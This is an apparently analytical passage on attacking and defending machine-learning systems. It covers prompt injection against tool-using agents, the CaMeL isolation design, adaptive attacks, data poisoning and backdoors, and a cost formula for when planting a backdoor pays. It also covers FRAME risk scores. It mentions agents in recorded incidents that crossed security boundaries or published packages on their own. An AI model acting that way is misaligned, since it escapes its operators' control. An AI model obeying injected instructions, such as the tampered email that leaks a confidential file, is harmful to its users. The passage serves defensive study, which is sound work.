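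A filter works best when a program can recognise the forbidden result exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, and such code takes very little compute compared with another model call. An application can search a reply for a password it has stored, but it has no comparable list of every harmful email an agent might send.

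Filters that have to judge meaning are less reliable. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of published defences on agents built on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each defence faced a fixed set of attacks and adaptive attacks, which an attacker developed by watching the defence respond. Taking the most successful attack of each kind against each defence, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including the input filter PIGuard, let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The paper attributes this partly to defences that judge each piece of text separately without checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task.

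### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The other approach assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and restricts what can happen next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

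Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. The privileged model writes a plan that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the document's name, fetches that document and sends it to Bob's address from the user's contacts. An attacker who has tampered with the email can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model writes it without reading the email, but can still make the quarantined model return the name of a confidential file. The interpreter records that this name came from an email, and a rule can block the send unless Bob already has permission to read the file or the user approves.

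An ordinary sandbox, which limits the whole agent to certain tools, would not catch this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with comparable task performance. AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed, so the stronger argument for CaMeL is its design. Its interpreter applies the same rules whatever the text says, so persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker. An adaptive attacker would instead look for gaps in the rules or faults in the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that strong guarantees about data flow are difficult because the interpreter uses Python, and Python programs can change their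 own behaviour as they run.

CaMeL also has drawbacks that the benchmark result doesn't measure. Each request needs a planning step and separate calls to read untrusted text, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules. The design is poorly suited to tasks in which the agent has to follow a document's instructions, because the privileged model doesn't read the document and so can't plan those steps.

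The design also doesn't protect the content of an answer. In the earlier marketing email example, the quarantined model could not mark the message about the contract deadline as read, because it has no tools. But if it summarised the whole inbox in one call, it could still leave that message out.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

The defender has to choose a defence first, and the attacker can then study it. Suppose a filter blocks 950 of 1,000 known attacks. Testing the filter on all 1,000 gives an attack success rate of 5 per cent, but an attacker who tries them in random order will get through after about 20 attempts on average, and can then reuse whatever worked. A fair test therefore lets the attacker know the defence, or at least watch how it responds and try again.

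Adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences tested against them, including many that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks (*Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026).

Even a strong standard test such as AutoAttack can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. A 2021 model in the RobustBench table, which has an unusual final component, scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but only 64.20 per cent when testers also used adversarial examples prepared on the ordinary robust model it was built from. Another defence, MeanSparse, scored 75.28 per cent, above the current leader's score. It suppresses small variations inside the network, which can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. When testers calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of that operation, its accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent, putting it in second place.

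An adaptive test gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. When Guo and colleagues trained a language model to attack their finished system, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising during training, although the output monitor slowed the rise.

### When poisoned data weakens an input defence

Adversarial training and smoothing both depend on the training data. Mehra and colleagues used this dependence to attack smoothing at training time. They made barely visible changes to training images of one class, kept the labels correct, and chose the changes to make the trained model's certified radius for that class as small as possible. Like other poisoning attacks, this is a bilevel problem, but the attacker targets the certified radius instead of the error rate.

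On CIFAR-10, Mehra and colleagues targeted pictures of ships. When the victim trained on noisy images, the usual preparation for smoothing, the poison cut the average certified radius for ships from 0.52 to 0.06. The share of ships that the smoothed model classified correctly fell from 86 to 27 per cent. With two more elaborate training methods, the radius fell less, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27. Poison prepared against one method also worked against the others. They did not try the attack on ImageNet because of the computation it would need.

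Attackers had to adapt their poison to defeat smoothing. An attack designed for ordinary training cut an ordinary model's accuracy on the target class from 93 per cent to almost zero, but a model trained on noisy images was still 88 per cent accurate on that class.

The smaller certificates are still valid, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem. The file detector in the first worked example has a single threshold, so a file's certified radius is its distance from that threshold. A malicious file at 6 has a radius of 1 with the original threshold, but only 0.17 after an attacker adds 20 poisoned files. A developer with trusted test images could notice that the radii for one class had shrunk if they checked each class separately.

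Researchers have also adapted smoothing to cover the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes versions that treat training and prediction together as one function and add noise to the training set. Their certificates limit the effect of changed labels or planted triggers. The defender has to obtain this guarantee separately from the one for inputs.

A backdoor can also get past a defence that works on a clean model. Adversarial training and smoothing cover small changes to an input, but a sticker or other object that replaces a patch of the image usually changes it far more than these defences allow for. A filter designed to detect the faint, unnatural patterns of adversarial examples may also miss a sticker or an object in the scene, such as TrojanWorld's magenta sphere.

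## What each phase costs the attacker and the defender

An attacker who could act in either phase would probably choose the one where the intended harm takes the least effort. Planting a backdoor during training tends to take more work at the start and less for each later use. Attacking through inputs takes less preparation, but the attacker may have to search for a working input again for every new target.

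### The two phases side by side

| | Preparation phase (training-time attack) | Control phase (inference-time attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to change the data, labels, rewards, simulator or model file that the victim relies on | A way to supply an input, or to edit something the model will read |
| Knowledge needed | Almost none for simple backdoors; the victim's likely architecture and training settings for subtle ones | Full parameters for the strongest searches; queries or a substitute model can replace them |
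| When the attacker learns whether it worked | After the victim has trained and deployed the model, if at all | Usually at once, if the attacker can see the answer or its effect |
| Uses from one success | One chosen input for targeted poisoning; any number for a backdoor, until somebody removes it | Often one, though some inputs work repeatedly or on several models |
| How the victim notices | Odd training data, lower accuracy or a successful trigger search | Odd inputs, bursts of queries or a wrong action in the logs |
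| How the victim undoes it | Removes the source, then repairs or retrains the model and replaces every copy | Blocks the input and reverses its effects; the weakness remains |

Many attackers can't choose which phase to attack. A customer who writes to a chatbot usually can't alter its training data, and someone who plants comments on web pages may never find out which models were trained on them.

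A mistake wastes more time and work for a poisoner than for an input attacker, who can drop a failed attempt within seconds and try a different one. A poisoner has to commit the whole effort first and may then wait months for a training run to learn whether the attack worked.

### When planting pays for itself

Let $F$ be the cost of one attempt to plant a backdoor and $p$ the chance that it works, so that the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Using the backdoor costs $t$ each time, for getting the trigger into an input. Without a backdoor, each use requires a fresh input attack, which costs $e$. Over $n$ uses, planting is cheaper on average if $F/p + nt < ne$, which gives

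$$n > \frac{F}{p\,(e-t)}$$

The three costs can be measured in money, hours or queries, as long as they all use the same unit. An attacker who can try only once faces the same threshold on average, because a failed attempt costs $F$ and each use still costs $e$. If a triggered use costs as much as a fresh attack, planting never saves the attacker anything.

The table uses invented figures, with $F = 10{,}000$ and $t = 1$ throughout.

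| Situation | $p$ | $e$ | Uses before planting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting always works | 1 | 50 | 205 |
| Planting works one time in five | 0.2 | 50 | 1,021 |
| Better defences make input attacks ten times as expensive | 1 | 500 | 21 |
| The attacker can use each input attack ten times | 1 | 5.9 | 2,041 |

A developer who strengthens only the input defences therefore makes planting more attractive to attackers. In the last row, the attacker spends 49 on a single search and 1 on delivering each of ten uses, so the average cost per use falls to 5.9.

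The formula ignores the risk of exposure. Suppose each use has a chance $q$ of leading the victim to find and remove the backdoor. It then lasts for $1/q$ uses on average, and planting pays only if

$$q < \frac{p\,(e-t)}{F}$$

With $e = 50$, this limit is 0.49 per cent if planting always works and about 0.1 per cent if it works one time in five. An attacker who uses the trigger rarely can stay hidden longer but takes longer to recover the cost of planting it.

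Retraining can remove the backdoor sooner. If the owner replaces the model every month with one trained on clean data, the attacker in the first row has to fit 205 uses into a month, or about seven a day. But if the poison is still in the dataset, each retraining can plant the backdoor again at no cost to the attacker.

Further clean training weakens different backdoors at different rates, and those rates can change as training continues. In the language-switching tests by Souly and colleagues, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 further training steps.

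An attacker who needs a result this week can't wait for a training run, however little effort each later use would take. But some planted instructions could spread without further work by the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with assumed rates, in which two kinds of agents pass on a planted instruction. Neither kind spreads it fast enough among its own members to keep it going, but exchanges between the two make it grow by a factor of 1.092 per round. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381, and the instruction dies out.

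### Published figures

Published results supply some of the quantities in the formula, though no experiment covers all of them for one attack.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Control of 0.01% of the images in a web dataset (Carlini and colleagues) | At most $60 a year | Calculated from 2023 domain prices |
| Poisoned documents for a gibberish backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | Measured, up to 13 billion parameters |
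| Web pages to try in order to place 250 comments (Graf and colleagues) | About 190,000 | Estimated |
| Preparing poisoned images by gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | Under 4 GPU hours | Measured |
| Preparing poisoned records for a world model with SWAAP (Hu and colleagues) | 1 to 2 hours, plus about 10 minutes | Measured on one workstation |
| Estimating one gradient for an input with 10,000 features | 20,000 queries | Calculated for the simplest method |
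| Attempts per successful prompt injection (Dziemian and colleagues) | About 12 to 200, depending on the model | Calculated from measured success rates |

The computing time for SWAAP leaves out much of the work. Hu and colleagues also collected 50,000 clean records, ten times as many as the victim used for fine-tuning. Their timings don't include gaining access to the victim's logs, which could cost far more than two hours on a graphics card.

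Whether planting is cheaper than injection depends heavily on how many injection attempts each success takes. Suppose that one web comment, one injection attempt and one triggered input all cost the same, and that planting always works. If planting takes 190,000 comments, it becomes cheaper after 955 uses against a model that takes 200 injection attempts per success, and after 17,273 uses against one that takes 12. This is only a rough illustration, because software could post comments far more cheaply than a person can write injection attempts, and a planted trigger that produces gibberish is much less useful to an attacker than a hijacked agent.

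In the formula, $p$ also has to include the chance of getting the poison into the training set, which most published success rates leave out. It depends, too, on how much the attacker knows about the victim. Geiping and colleagues report success rates of 45 per cent on a matching architecture and 8 per cent on a less similar one. With the invented costs from the first row of the table, those rates would raise the threshold to 454 and 2,552 uses respectively.

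Hu and colleagues compared the two phases on the pushing task, where the SWAAP poisoning attack lowered the score from 1,784 to 1,641. Changing each value in the deployed agent's observed states by up to 0.01 had no effect, and changing each by up to 0.02 lowered the score to 1,719. The poisoner has to carry out the attack only once, while the other attacker has to intervene whenever the agent runs. But the test doesn't show that poisoning is stronger in general, since a larger change to the observations might have done more damage. Hu and colleagues also point out that the two attackers have different kinds of access.

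### What defence costs

| Cost | Protecting training | Protecting the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | Levine and Feizi's certified vote reached about 70% on CIFAR-10 | Robust models lost an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison |
| Extra computation | At least 500 models to certify an answer against 250 documents | About nine times as much per step for adversarial training; 100 to 10,000 runs per answer for smoothing |
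| A false alarm | Discards good data or a good model | Refuses a legitimate request or interrupts a task |
| Repair after an attack | Tracing the source and retraining | Blocking the input and reversing its effects |

How much compute a defence uses depends partly on whether it runs during training or inference. Adversarial training protects the deployed model but uses nearly all of its extra compute before deployment, while smoothing uses extra compute for every answer. Suppose ordinary training takes as much compute as a million answers. Adversarial training that takes nine times as much adds the compute of eight million answers, while smoothing with 100 noisy copies adds the compute of 99 answers for each one given. Adversarial training then uses less extra compute in total once the model has given 80,809 answers, although it offers no certificate of robustness.

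Extra computation at deployment can also limit the damage from poisoned training data. Hu and colleagues varied the number and length of the plans that TD-MPC2 compares before each action, and the walking humanoid's scores were as follows.

| Plans compared | Steps per plan | Score after clean fine-tuning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 788 | 347 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 875 | 656 |
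| 1,024 | 6 | 812 | 87 |

Comparing four times as many plans recovered much of the lost performance. But planning further ahead made the poisoned agent far worse, probably because prediction errors add up over a longer plan. Each score is an average over only ten episodes, and scores varied widely from episode to episode.

False alarms have different consequences in the two phases. When Hu and colleagues screened the walking task's training data, their detector flagged one of ten poisoned trajectories and one of ten clean ones, so an alarm didn't help the developer distinguish between them. Acting on an alarm would discard 500 records, which are easy to replace in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. A developer who discards a whole language model because of a mistaken backdoor alarm has to train another. A false alarm at deployment usually affects only one request, but false alarms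 can recur with every input the model receives.

Blocking a malicious input is much faster than retraining, but the defender has to know which of the two the attack requires. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an agent with a dormant instruction in its memory and a later email that activates it. Deleting the email or replacing the model leaves the instruction in memory, and restoring the memory from a backup may bring it back. The defender may have to clean several kinds of stored state for the repair to last.

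### How FRAME scores an attack

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) try to turn such considerations into a score for each attack on a particular system. The system's owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer, and answers 33 questions. Some are about how easily this attacker could alter the training data or send inputs, and others are about how much harm a successful attack would do. Most answers become numbers from 0 to 1.

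FRAME links each attack to the conditions $M(a)$ that it depends on and multiplies their scores:

$$\text{feasibility}(a) = \prod_{f \in M(a)} \text{Score}(f)$$

A backdoor involves conditions from both phases, so its feasibility is the product of more terms than that of a simple evasion attack. If every condition scores 0.5, an attack with four conditions has a feasibility of 0.0625, and an attack with eight has about 0.004. Multiplying the scores treats the conditions as independent, but in practice they often occur together. For example, someone who can write to a dataset may also be able to set its labels.

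FRAME then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. It multiplies this number by the success rate of similar attacks in published research, to give a likelihood $L(a)$. For attacks that can work both digitally and physically, it combines the two likelihoods. The final score also includes the impact $I(a)$:

$$S(a) = \min\big(10\, L(a)\, I(a),\ 10\big)$$

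Some attacks automatically score zero, such as one that requires white-box access when the attacker has neither complete knowledge of the model nor full access to its workings.

The table shows the highest score for each kind of attack on five of the six systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed. Where no poisoning attack was among the top five, the table gives the fifth-highest score as an upper limit.

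| System | Attacker | Input attack | Attack that involves poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Reviewer | 5.98 | At most 2.68 |
| Malware detection in email | Outside sender | 7.48 | At most 4.47 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | 7.48 | 4.69 |
| Beam selection on a satellite | Infected devices | 7.39 | 6.41 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Infected devices | 5.54 | 7.00 |

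Poisoning ranked first only in the mobile network, where the system retrains on traffic from the attacker's own devices. An attacker who can send inputs there can therefore also add to the training data. Because the scores were rescaled, they are better suited to ranking attacks on one system than to comparing systems.

### How well the scoring was tested

The tests of FRAME measured whether people agreed with its results, not whether its scores predict attacks. People who worked on each system said whether they agreed that the five top-ranked attacks were that system's most serious risks. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then rated the results together and gave them an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

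The specialists had already seen FRAME's ranking when they gave these ratings, which may have influenced them. The test would have been stronger if they had ranked the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking, or if FRAME had been compared with a simpler method. Shapira and colleagues also didn't check the scores against real incidents. The specialists pointed out that the questionnaire leaves out how many queries an attacker could send before monitoring caught them, which matters for cost.

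ChatGPT extracted the success rates from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, so the rates may be too high for a typical target.

Two of the formulas have problems. The paper says that impact rises with severity, but prints it as

$$I(a) = \prod_{i}\big(1-\text{Score}(i)\big)$$

which falls as severity rises. A single harm with a severity of 0.8 would have an impact of 0.2, and the worst possible harm would have none. Subtracting the product from 1 would give the behaviour that the text describes, so this may be a misprint.

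The other problem is that the scoring of defences counts the attack's success rate twice. After adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score, which already includes the old success rate, by the new success rate. In the review system, a new rate of 30 per cent lowers the top score from 5.98 to 1.80. If an attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time both before and after training, the defence would have achieved nothing, yet the score would still fall by 70 per cent. Dividing the new rate by the old one before multiplying would avoid this. The revised score also leaves out any accuracy lost and computation added by the defence.

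### Which phase appears in recorded incidents

Counting publicly recorded incidents is a poor way to tell which phase attackers prefer. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes researchers' exercises as well as real attacks. Public vulnerability records list software flaws whether or not anybody has exploited them, and a poisoned dataset may never get an entry because it isn't a flaw in a particular program.

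The *Compositional Threat Analysis*, which reviewed evidence up to August 2026, separates laboratory demonstrations from confirmed attacks. It lists several kinds of real incident, including destructive instructions, self-spreading software packages, persistent changes to an agent's stored state and programs tricked into misusing their authority. Most of these involve inputs, stored state or ordinary software, and the list doesn't include a backdoor that an attacker planted in a deployed model's parameters. Some agents on the list crossed security boundaries or published software packages on their own. These incidents may not fit either phase because there may have been no attacker.

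Input attacks may be easier to carry out than training-time attacks, easier to notice, or both. A successful injection can leave a malicious email and a wrong action in the logs. A backdoor leaves no such evidence until somebody uses it, which might be years after it was planted.

Even after the trigger appears, investigators may misclassify the attack. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a backdoor, a poisoned memory and an ordinary prompt injection can all leave the same record of tool calls. If investigators find a suspicious phrase in the input and stop there, they may record the attack as an injection and miss the planted behaviour that made the phrase work. Running the same input through a clean model could expose the difference, but the victim may not have one.

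Suppose that 100 input attacks and 100 poisonings succeed in a year, and that victims identify and report 40 of the input attacks and 2 of the poisonings. The public record would show 20 input attacks for every poisoning, although the two were equally common. Readers couldn't correct for this bias from the counts alone, because two reported poisonings could be half of four or 2 per cent of 100.

Searching for poison directly avoids some of this bias. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets this way and found none, but such a search finds only the type of poisoning it is designed to detect.
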